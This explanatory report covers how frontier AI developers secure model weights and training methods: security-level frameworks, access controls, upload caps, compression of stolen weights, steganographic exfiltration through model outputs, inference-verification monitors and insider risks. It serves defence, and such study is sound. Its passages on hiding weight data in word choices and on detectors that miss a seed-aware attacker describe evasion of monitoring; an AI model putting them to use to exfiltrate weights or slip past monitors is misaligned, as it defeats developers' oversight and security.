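Google DeepMind created SL2+ itself by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals to SL2, such as background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and simulated attacks. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, describes this as a higher standard for misuse risks than the company had before. Google DeepMind adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so two companies could both aim for SL3 and use rather different measures.

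Its recommendations also have exceptions. The company may accept weaker security if it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if the company decides that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. The first exception makes sense for a single company, because protecting its model achieves little if thieves can get the same abilities from another developer's. But if every company used this exception, each could justify weak security by citing the others, and none would have to improve.

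OpenAI's rules look stricter because they are requirements, but the hardest part was missing. As a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and began preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was its first model to cross the threshold and described the safeguards it thought necessary. OpenAI has since released the model.

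The pause suggests the rule had some effect. But if a developer already has a model waiting when it writes a standard, it is under pressure to choose one it can meet quickly.

Some thresholds are of little use for deciding how well to guard a model's weights. METR quotes xAI's main test for biology and chemistry, under which the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This measures how often the model refuses, but someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals, so the security team needs to know what a thief could do with the model after that.

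### Anthropic's move from commitment to recommendation

Anthropic's 2025 policy still made safeguards a condition of training and release. For more capable future models, these included a security standard equivalent to SL4, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In February 2026, Anthropic turned that standard into a recommendation for the whole industry, but kept its commitment to ASL-3, which it already had in place.

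Anthropic's main argument is the one it gave for dropping its promise to pause, that one careful company cannot keep the risk low while others press ahead. In the case of theft, someone who wants a particular ability can go to whichever company guards it worst, so

protection of an ability = the lowest security among the developers whose models have it.

If four companies have equally dangerous models and three of them are at SL2, the fourth does little for public safety by moving to SL4. Google DeepMind likewise thinks its recommended levels will have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

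Anthropic also gave some practical reasons. It had expected its thresholds to produce clear warnings that would persuade governments and other companies to act. But once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer rule out danger, and the results didn't prove it either. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Meanwhile, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic says it could have made its higher standards easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.

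The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic presents its recommendations as what the industry must do to keep the risk low, so a company that does less is by its own account not doing enough. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will weaken their promises without adding anything in return. They also think that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

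They still view the change fairly positively. A footnote in the old promise let Anthropic lower its protections if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protections. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force an expensive upgrade or a pause. Williams and Freund would rather the company state honestly what it will do than retain a promise it would probably have broken. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, although Anthropic still largely assesses its own work.

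The collective-action argument holds only when several companies have similar models. If one company is ahead, thieves have no similar but less protected model to steal, so the leader's security is the only protection. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that it alone has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research. The delay would last until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. But the promise does not cover a model that reaches only the threshold for novel biological weapons. Anthropic could be the only company with such a model and have no firm commitment to go beyond ASL-3, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

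### A worked example

If a model gives novices significant help with a known biological weapon, and no open-weight model gives as much, the security team can begin by asking who might steal the model.

The novices who would gain most from the model are also the least able to steal it. A criminal group might manage the theft and then sell copies or demand a ransom. An employee might leak the weights out of conviction. A state has less use for the weapons advice, since it can hire biologists, but may want the model for its other abilities. For each possible thief, the expected harm is roughly

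chance of theft × chance that a copy reaches someone who wants such a weapon × extra chance that they succeed × harm if they do.

Google DeepMind's framework would recommend SL2+. The company reasons that the people who would benefit most "are unlikely to pose a substantial exfiltration threat" at the level of organised criminals. That is probably true, but the thief and the eventual user may be different people. Once a thief publishes the weights, the second term in the formula rises to nearly 1. The extra measures in SL2+ partly address this problem.

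Anthropic would apply its ASL-3 standard, and it recommends that the industry take precautions against opportunistic theft. In 2025 it argued that a jailbreak that works on every kind of request was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people access to an unguarded model, which is partly why ASL-3 does not cover theft by sophisticated insiders. OpenAI would require its High standard, and Amazon would promise appropriate safeguards.

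Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic thinks this model needs protection against a determined state, which seems reasonable. But criminals or insiders could put the weights online, which is a good reason to adopt the goal of RAND's SL3, the first level meant to stop them. Most of that reason would disappear if an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

The team should not wait for proof that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 as a precaution while it was still unsure whether its model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI added security controls in June 2025 as its models approached the High capability level in biology.

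A later model might also be able to do the work of a team of AI researchers. An amateur could do little with this ability, because using automated research to build better models takes a great deal of computing power. A state or a large company has that power and could use the stolen model to build more capable ones, which might then help with weapons, hacking and much else. So there are fewer plausible thieves, but they are far more capable and have much more to gain.

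The companies would not all recognise this moment at the same time. Google DeepMind's threshold for SL4 is a model that can replace any of its teams working on AI capabilities at a similar cost. Anthropic's is a model that can replace all of its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a superhuman research agent, or a pace of development, sustained for several months, that produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. A model that doubled the pace of progress might therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

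Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend about SL4 at this point, and OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt until the company has specified a standard. SL4 may not be enough to meet Anthropic's stated aim, which is that theft should not make catastrophe significantly more likely even when a top-tier state is behind it. RAND designed SL4 to stop such states' standard operations, but a state might mount a top-priority operation to steal a model that can automate AI research. Stopping that would require SL5, which RAND thought nobody could achieve in 2024. To close this gap, Anthropic plans to fund unconventional research into security against the best-resourced attackers, but a research project does not protect a model that already exists.

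Timing makes the decision harder. Reaching SL4 may mean changing how data centres are set up, and RAND warned that some of the work for SL5 could take years. A developer that expects to build a model that needs SL4 or SL5 has to start the security work while the models it is training still need much less.

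## Stopping outsiders from copying the model weights

To steal a model's weights over the internet, an outsider has to get into the developer's network, reach a machine that holds a usable copy, and send out roughly a terabyte of data. Developers try to make each step harder because no single barrier is reliable enough.

Anthropic listed ten of its barriers in a February 2026 risk report. Its August report lists the same ten, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report.

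| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cloud storage restrictions | Block the writing of weights to storage outside the company's security perimeter |
| Network segmentation | Separates systems of different sensitivity, so that access to one does not give access to the next |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations |
| Short sessions | Make privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour |
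| Two-party authorisation | Makes a second employee approve access to the weights |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets employees' devices run only approved software |
| Hardware security keys | Tie each login to a physical token and the genuine website |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved company devices log in to systems that contain weights |
| Egress bandwidth limits | Slow the flow of data out of sensitive environments |
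| Centralised monitoring | Collects logs in one place and flags unusual patterns automatically |

Anthropic designed these controls to stop most attackers without state backing, such as criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. The controls are not meant to stop states that target the company specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, or sophisticated insiders. In August, Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet keep these stronger attackers out. The public version of the August report lists the ten controls but omits caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so readers can't tell how completely each control works.

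Google DeepMind has its own set of measures, called SL2+. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that it gives third parties access to its most capable models through an API to keep the weights and source code under control. This keeps customers away from the weights file but does not stop an intruder who breaks into the servers behind the API.

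### Reducing the copies and the routes to them

A security team starts by finding every copy of the weights, including any left behind by experiments, backups and tests. The team deletes the copies nobody needs and moves the rest into a few controlled stores. Cloud storage restrictions then prevent new copies from being made elsewhere, so an intruder who tries to copy the weights to an outside account gets an error. The restrictions fail if the intruder can change the cloud policy or read the weights from a running server's memory.

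A company that sells access to its model can only reduce the number of copies of the weights so far, because every group of machines that answers customers needs the weights in memory. Anthropic, for example, offered Claude Opus 4.6 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains why these copies are more exposed than the ones used in training. During training, the weights keep changing and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. A finished model's weights stay unchanged in memory while it answers millions of requests, so a spy can collect them in pieces over a long period and the pieces will still fit together.

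The team then limits how people and programs can reach the remaining copies. Customers only need to send and receive text, so their connection does not have to allow file copying. If the network is segmented, an intruder who takes over an office machine still has to break through another boundary to reach the weights. But if an engineer opens a connection for a test and forgets to close it, the intruder may be able to bypass that boundary. Anthropic therefore runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code, for instance to check that machines that should not exchange traffic still can't.

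Network source policies and hourly logins make stolen credentials less useful. If a thief uses a stolen token from their own computer, the cloud service rejects the request because it comes from the wrong network. Neither control stops a thief who works quickly from a hijacked machine inside the approved network. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send 4.5 terabytes in an hour, so hourly logins help much more if the developer also limits bandwidth.

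### Restricting software and devices

Binary allowlisting lets an employee's computer run only programs on an approved list, so a malware program can't start, however it arrives. But engineers need programming tools, and an approved tool may run whatever script an attacker gives it. AI coding agents add to the problem because they constantly write and run new code. Anthropic reported in February that most employees who used its coding agent let it change code and run simple commands without asking each time.

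Hardware security keys protect staff against fake login pages. Each key is a small device that answers a login request only if the request comes from the genuine website, so a fake site gets nothing it can reuse. Device authorisation adds a check on the computer, so a thief who has the password and the key still needs an approved laptop. Both checks happen at login, so they do not help if malware on an approved laptop takes over a session the owner has already opened.

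### Encrypting the weights in storage and in use

Encrypting stored weights protects them from someone who steals a drive or finds an old backup, as long as the key is kept elsewhere. But a server has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model at a useful speed, and an intruder who controls the server can then read them from memory.

Confidential computing is meant to protect model weights while they are in use. The processor creates a protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's operating system and the cloud company's software can't read. Before the enclave receives the key to decrypt the weights, the hardware measures the software inside it and signs the result. A keyserver compares the signed measurement with a list of approved software and sends the key only if it finds a match. This should stop a dishonest cloud administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the software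 underneath the enclave, from reading the weights.

In the design Anthropic has described, the keyserver ultimately determines whether an environment is trustworthy. Anthropic has also considered having the program that loads the model require a safety classifier's signature before the model can run. This would make it harder for an intruder on the company's own servers to use the model without its filters. Anthropic wrote a white paper on such systems with the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. According to Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5 when the technology is available.

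The signed measurement shows which software is running, but not whether that software has flaws. An attacker can get inside the enclave by exploiting a bug in an approved program, or can take over the keyserver and approve a program of their own. Jain and colleagues, citing earlier work, say confidential computing adds about 10–20% to latency (the delay before a user gets an answer). They also point out that every machine and accelerator involved has to support it, because one unprotected component defeats the protection.

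NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators hold the weights unencrypted in their own memory, even with confidential computing switched on. The hardware controls which software may read that memory, but someone with the skill and equipment to probe the chip directly might get around that control. Encrypting the memory would slow down the model, because the accelerator reads the weights constantly.

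Physical access is a problem for any developer that rents its computers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a competent espionage team inside Amazon, Google or Microsoft could get weights out of a machine without much difficulty. It bases this on how hard it is to protect a computer from someone who can open it, not on a known theft. The argument is awkward for Anthropic because corporate spies are among the attackers it aims to stop. In October 2026, Anthropic added physical data-centre security to its public goals, partly because it is building more data centres of its own.

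### Scrambling the memory

Jain and colleagues built CloakLM to make the contents of an accelerator's memory less useful to a spy who captures them. Ordinary software stores weights in long, continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order, so the raw bytes can reveal where each layer begins and what shape it has. An earlier attack, Hermes, rebuilt a neural network exactly, using only the traffic between a server's main processor and its accelerator.

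CloakLM is software that protects model weights in three ways. It shapes the traffic on that connection so that a spy has less bandwidth to use. It shuffles the weights within and between layers, so the order in which the accelerator reads them no longer matches the model's structure. It also scatters the weights across physical memory, so a spy gets fragments, while the legitimate software uses a map to see a normal layout. Jain and colleagues report that Llama and Qwen models run at near-native speed with CloakLM, which needs no new hardware.

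Anyone who gets the map can put the model back together, so CloakLM does not defend against an attacker who controls the server's operating system. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested a related defence and found a way around much of it. Their defender periodically changes the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen at different times don't match. In part of a model called attention, the result depends on two tables of weights, Q and K, only through the product QᵀK. The defender can pick any invertible matrix O, replace Q with (O⁻¹)ᵀQ and replace K with OK. The product stays the same:

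((O⁻¹)ᵀQ)ᵀ(OK) = QᵀO⁻¹OK = QᵀK.

But an attacker can also use the unchanged product as a reference for lining up the stolen pieces. Brown and colleagues recovered useful weights for one layer after only tens of training steps. Rebuilding a whole model was much harder, so the defence may still delay an attacker.

### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth in importance among possible security projects and a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. The module is specialised hardware that protects weights from theft or misuse and resists physical interference.

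Banks already keep cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant devices, which use the keys internally and never release them. Doing the same for a model is harder because a key is only a few hundred bits long, whereas a frontier model's weights take up a terabyte or more, and the accelerator has to read them again for every token it produces. Cloudflare's *Unweight* notes that the main computing units in NVIDIA's H100 accelerator can process data nearly 600 times faster than its memory can deliver it. A separate module that passed weights to the accelerator over a slow, closely guarded connection would make this bottleneck much worse. The module would probably have to enclose the accelerators and their memory, which would make it more like a new kind of computer than an improved version of the devices banks use. It would still have to send answers out to customers.

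### Limiting the data that leaves

Model weights are so large that an intruder needs much longer to send them out of a network than to send a stolen password or a confidential email. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposed in 2024 that developers take advantage of this by capping how much data can leave their inference servers, the machines that run the model for users. Anthropic included preliminary limits of this kind in its ASL-3 protections in May 2025.

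A cap has the great advantage that it does not depend on how the intruder got in. If only 10 gigabytes can leave a data centre, nobody can steal more than 10 gigabytes over its network. The time a thief needs is

size of the weights in bits ÷ bits sent per second.

A trillion weights at 8 bits each take up 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte. Sending them takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 megabits per second it takes 9.3 days, which gives a security team a reasonable chance to notice. If the thief first compresses the weights tenfold, sending them at this slower speed takes only 22 hours.

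The cap has to limit the total traffic through all exits. If ten data centres each allowed 10 megabits per second, an intruder could take a tenth of the weights from each and finish in 22 hours without compressing them. The cap also has to run on equipment the intruder doesn't control, or the intruder can turn it off.

The company can't set the cap below the rate at which it sends answers to paying customers without cutting some of them off. Suppose a service produces a million tokens per second. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000, recording each choice takes 17 bits, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. The service then sends 17 megabits per second on an ordinary day, which is enough to carry the whole terabyte in 5.4 days. The company probably needs a higher cap for busy periods.

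Real services may be in a worse position. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about a terabyte in size, so a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day. These are rough guesses, but one commenter on the post put both figures at between 1 and 10 terabytes, counting traffic per data centre, which leads to much the same conclusion. Another commenter objected that somebody would notice if a thief used the entire connection and every request to OpenAI failed for 24 hours. A careful thief would therefore have to hide the weights inside answers that still look normal.

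The developer can also compress its answers before sending them. Text compresses much better than weights do, so this lets the developer lower the cap and slow a thief down without affecting customers. If compression cut the traffic in the example to a fifth, the cap could also fall to a fifth, and the theft would take 27 days instead of 5.4. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests that the most capable models could give only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for customers. This would leave a thief with very little bandwidth, but the quality of the service would depend on how well the weaker model asked its questions.

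### How small a thief could make the weights

Compression that preserves every bit does not help a thief much. Cloudflare's method shrinks weights by 15–22%, which would cut the copying time from 9.3 days to about 7.2 at best. But a thief can shrink the weights further by accepting some damage to the model and repairing it later with more training.

In January 2026, Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could compress a model's weights. Companies usually compress models to make them run faster, and the compressed version has to work straight away. A thief doesn't have this constraint. The researchers replaced small groups of weights with the nearest entries in a shared codebook, rebuilt the approximate weights, and trained the damaged model to recover its abilities. They tested the result on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

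| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

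Brown and colleagues describe the result at 1.15 bits as 16-fold compression, although 16 ÷ 1.15 is about 14. The exam score barely fell, but the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. The larger model lost far more, possibly because it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, compared with a billion for the smaller one.

The study also offers much weaker evidence that Llama-3-70B could shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per weight. The reconstructed weights were numerically close to the originals, but the study did not test whether the model still worked.

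All these ratios start from 16 bits per weight, but many companies already store their models more compactly. Kimi K3 uses 4 bits, so compressing it to 1.15 bits would shrink it only about 3.5-fold. The terabyte model in the example uses 8 bits, so it would shrink 7-fold, and copying it at 10 megabits per second would take 32 hours. Tenfold compression of that model is therefore somewhat beyond what the study achieved with little loss, and both Qwen models have far fewer than a trillion weights. Still, a developer would be unwise to assume that a thief needs the full file.

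Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a hidden theft might take. The thief controls a server and some customer accounts, and conceals the weights in the answers those accounts receive. The number of days is

T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the weights in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of the data that can carry hidden information. They assumed a model with 1.8 trillion 16-bit weights, 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages of text a day, and a hidden share of 10%. Without compression, the theft takes 6,000 days. With 32-fold compression it takes 188. If each account also receives one image a day, the two figures fall to 118 days and less than 4.

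If the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the text-only theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing it is 0.999ᵀ, where T is the number of days it takes. That is about 0.2% without compression and 83% with it. The 0.1% figure is a guess, though, and it matters as much as the compression. If it were 1%, the 83% would fall to 15%.

In the study, Brown and colleagues tried to make weights harder to compress, but extra training increased the compressed size by only 3–10%. They preferred forensic watermarks, which are small changes to the weights that record where and when a particular copy was in use. A watermark took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Watermarks can't prevent theft, but they help if the stolen model turns up online. They hardly help if a foreign government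 keeps the model to itself.

They also recommend setting upload limits as low as customers' needs allow. Images, audio and video need much more bandwidth than text, so they suggest generating those on separate machines. The servers that hold the language model then need only a low-bandwidth connection.

### Watching for anomalies

Centralised monitoring should catch a thief who gets past the other controls, for example by flagging an account that suddenly reads files it has never read before. Servers that run a model are easier to monitor than an office network because they do one predictable job. But their workload varies with customer demand, and a patient thief can stay within the normal range.

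A developer can also inspect the outgoing text. A simple filter looks for long strings of numbers, and a better one uses a language model to flag improbable text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a skilled attacker can evade both by hiding data in the choice between equally natural words. If "big" stands for 0 and "large" stands for 1, an ordinary sentence can carry one bit of the weights.

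### Checking that outputs come from the stated weights

Inference verification detects such hidden data by running the model again. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and the server then picks one with the help of random numbers. Those numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. In one common method, the server picks the token with the highest value of

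score ÷ temperature + random number for that token,

where the temperature is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. With the same weights, prompt, settings and seed, an honest server should therefore pick the same tokens every time. An intruder who hides data in the answer has to change some of them.

Rinberg and colleagues propose logging every prompt, answer and seed, and having a separate, trusted server recheck a random sample. Because this server already has the answer, it can check all the tokens in a single pass, which is typically 3–10 times faster than generating the answer again. The sampling has to be unpredictable, or an intruder could hide data only in the answers the server won't check.

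Honest servers can produce different tokens from the same input. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different totals. When two tokens have almost the same score, this difference can change which one is chosen. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed on honest traffic across four models. Between 41% and 87% of complete answers contained at least one difference, so an alarm for every mismatch would go off too often to be useful.

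Rinberg and colleagues estimate how easily rounding could explain each mismatch and flag those it is unlikely to explain. On a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, this cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what it would otherwise be, with a false-positive rate below 1%. A theft that would otherwise take about a day would take more than 200 days.

In a follow-up study, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the earlier detector to sound an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. On all four models, it missed an attacker who didn't know the seed, and it raised false alarms on every stream of honest traffic used for comparison. This was a harsh test, since Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine the flags. But it shows that a developer can't simply install the detector and rely on its alarms.

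Their own monitor adds up weak evidence over many answers. It starts with an evidence score of 1 and, after each answer, multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q).

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise. The monitor uses earlier trusted answers to make a cautious estimate, q, of how often these mismatches occur in honest traffic. The parameter λ sets how strongly each answer affects the score. If q is 10% and λ is 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other answer halves it. On honest traffic the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. If an attack makes 60% of answers suspicious, the score typically passes 200 after about seven answers.

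The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that score, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for errors in q raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms to 1%. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each with a different rule for how close two tokens must be for a mismatch to be tolerated. The guarantee holds only while honest traffic resembles the traffic used to estimate q, so a change in the software or in what customers ask may require a new estimate.

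This monitor caught the attacker who didn't know the seed in every simulation, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is harder to catch, because they can limit their changes to tokens that rounding might have changed anyway. On one Qwen model, the monitor caught such an attacker hiding 0.026 bits per token, but on another it missed one hiding 0.030 bits per token in every run of 250 answers. An intruder who controls the server may well learn the seed, since the server has to use it.

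Anthropic's prototype, announced in October 2026, applies the same general idea to its live service. Warr, who co-wrote both studies, works at Anthropic. The company first called the project "provable inference" but dropped the name because it no longer thinks mathematical proof is the only way to get enough assurance. The announcement gives no detection rate, so it is hard to tell how much hidden data the prototype would catch.

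Verification also requires that the intruder can't alter the logs or the checking server, or send data out by another route, such as the timing of messages. *DiFR* (2025), a related study of how to verify outputs despite rounding differences, notes that the checker needs the model's weights. A developer can therefore check its own service, but customers of a closed model can't check it independently. The checking server also holds another copy of the weights, which the security team must guard.

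An attacker who hides 0.03 bits in every token of a service that produces a million tokens per second would need about eight years to send the terabyte of weights. Compressing the weights to 1.15 bits each would reduce that to 14 months, by which time the model may be out of date. But a 256-bit cryptographic key would fit in about 8,500 tokens, and a stolen key might give the attacker a faster way to reach the weights.

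## Guarding against insiders, suppliers and tampering

Most barriers against outsiders work by distinguishing staff from strangers. An engineer who maintains the servers that run a model already has an approved laptop, a security key and a good reason to log in. A cap on outgoing data still slows an insider like this, but the engineer may know where the cap applies, which alarms the security team ignores and when a large transfer would look normal.

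Insiders have different motives, so one measure rarely works on all of them. Careless employees mean no harm when they leave a file in the wrong folder, paste a password into a chat or explain too much at a conference. The best remedies are training and tools that make it easy to work safely. Someone who takes a bribe, or gives in to a threat against their family, acts deliberately but may have been an excellent employee until then. A cloud provider's technician may have physical access to the machines that run the model, but the provider does the hiring and supervising. A senior executive often has wide access, and power over the people who are supposed to check it. An engineer, for example, may find it hard to refuse a request from the person who decides on promotions.

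### One request for access to the weights

In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for controlling access to its model weights. More than one person would have to authorise access, and an employee requesting it would have to give a reason and use a hardware security key. Access would be temporary and come with as few permissions as possible.

Suppose an engineer needs to find out why a model crashes on a new type of server. Anthropic also planned to provide research tools that run the model without giving her the weights, so she first checks whether she can do the job with those. If she can't, she requests permission to load the weights but not copy them, naming the model, the server and the fault. She then touches her security key, which a thief controlling her laptop remotely could not do. The system checks that her role allows the request and sends it to a second employee,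 who compares it with the fault report and approves it with his own key.

She then gets a credential that can load only this model on this server for two hours. When she finds the fault, another engineer has to review her fix before it goes live. The credential expires, and a security team that neither of them belongs to compares the record of her commands with the reason she gave.

The second employee is the weak point. If he sees twenty such requests a day, he may stop reading them. He may also be an accomplice. Suppose 50 people can approve requests and one of them is working with a dishonest engineer. If the engineer can choose the approver, the request always succeeds. If the system picks at random, it succeeds 1 time in 50, but after 35 attempts the chance of at least one success is

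1 − (49/50)³⁵ ≈ 51%.

The company therefore has to investigate odd requests that honest approvers turn down, not just block them. It also has to choose approvers who don't report to the person asking, or an executive can tell a subordinate to say yes. The company will also want a way to skip the second approval in emergencies, and a thief can try to use it.

An administrator who runs the approval software might switch the rule off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that works with security staff at AI companies, suggests enforcing the rule with cryptography instead. In a simple version, the company splits the key K that decrypts the weights into two shares. The first share, A, is a random string of bits, and the second is B = K ⊕ A, where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. Neither share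 alone reveals anything about K, but combining them restores it, since A ⊕ B = K. Changing the software's settings cannot supply a missing share. However, the machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so anyone who controls that machine can steal the key.

### Roles, vetting and time limits

Two-party authorisation works only if the company separates roles, so that the engineer who asks for access doesn't also maintain the approval software or manage the logs. Thiergart and colleagues sort every job into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office staff to the custodians of the weights, and want at least one custodian to take part in every operation on the weights. Keeping roles separate is hard in practice because people tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs, and only two or three people on a team may understand a critical system.

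Vetting becomes stricter at each level. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the candidate and their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level must report foreign contacts, and those at the fourth must give notice of travel.

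A clean record is weak evidence that an employee can be trusted, because a foreign agency may have trained them for the job before the screening or may recruit them after it. Private employers also can't search everything a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against top-priority state operations. They suggest that governments might help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. Some insider crimes follow months of visible resentment or conflict with colleagues, so personnel records can help a security team, though using them reduces employees' privacy.

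Time limits on access reduce the number of people who have it on any given day. They do little to prevent a theft that can be completed before the access expires, and they lose their value if managers renew everyone's access automatically.

### Logs that the logged person cannot alter

A dishonest engineer who can edit the logs can remove the evidence. The usual remedy is to send each entry immediately to a separate system, where the engineer's account can add entries but not change or delete them. The company can also chain the entries together with

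hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ),

where H is a function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so an auditor who kept a recent fingerprint will notice. If the log's administrator holds the only copies, they can rewrite the entry and recalculate the whole chain.

Even a perfect log may show nothing suspicious, because the person was authorised to do what it records. Logs also miss anything done away from the computer, such as photographing a screen. Anthropic's 2024 plans included planting fake model weights. Opening these gives a much clearer signal because nobody has a legitimate reason to do so, but an insider who knows which files are fake will avoid them.

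### Suppliers

AI companies also rely on people they did not hire, including those who write their software libraries and build their chips. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report on protecting training methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts, who thought even amateurs could attack a company through the outside software it uses. Most AI development depends on open-source code, and an attacker may only need to slip a malicious package into it. Tampering with hardware is much harder because it takes physical access or a relationship with the manufacturer.

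Anthropic planned to scan incoming software packages and buy staff computers directly from approved manufacturers. Scanning finds known problems more easily than new ones. A developer can also freeze the version of each library it uses, which blocks a malicious update but delays security fixes.

For hardware, Thiergart and colleagues want contracts that pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and background screening of people who work on critical components. The developer should also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for instance by checking that they reject unsigned code. But contracts don't stop a spy at the factory from altering a few chips, and testing a sample can miss them. Buying from several suppliers would limit the damage, but several aren't always available.

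### Protecting training methods

Weights are files, so a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers. Its training methods are spread across code, documents, slides and messages, and are known to the people who use them. Some methods can be explained in a few sentences, so a cap on outgoing data would not stop them from leaking. Experts at the RAND workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism, the central idea behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

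Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. If a company kept two years of such progress to itself, a thief who learned all of it could reach the same performance with

2^(24/8) = 8

times less computing power. The thief would still need chips, data and skilled engineers, but could use the methods to improve every later model.

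The researchers list 44 ways of stealing methods. Most also work against weights, but they added six specifically for methods. A spy can draw secrets out of an employee in conversation, learn them from a former employee, read a screen over somebody's shoulder, or watch and listen from inside or outside the building. An attacker might also poison a model's training data so that the model later reveals secrets. Even without an attacker, an internal coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal one team's secrets to another.

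Their main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets among groups so that few people know all of them. The report sets out five levels that correspond to RAND's levels for weights:

- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it, and the company has a set procedure for departing staff.
- At level 3, each compartment has a formal list of members, and staff can't use personal devices for AI research.
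- At level 4, compartments have separate encryption, and employees report relationships and follow strict travel rules. The company may set "canary traps", in which different people get slightly different false details so that a leak points to its source.
- At level 5, nobody belongs to more than one of the most secret compartments, all work on the secrets takes place in approved secure locations, and some staff may live on site.

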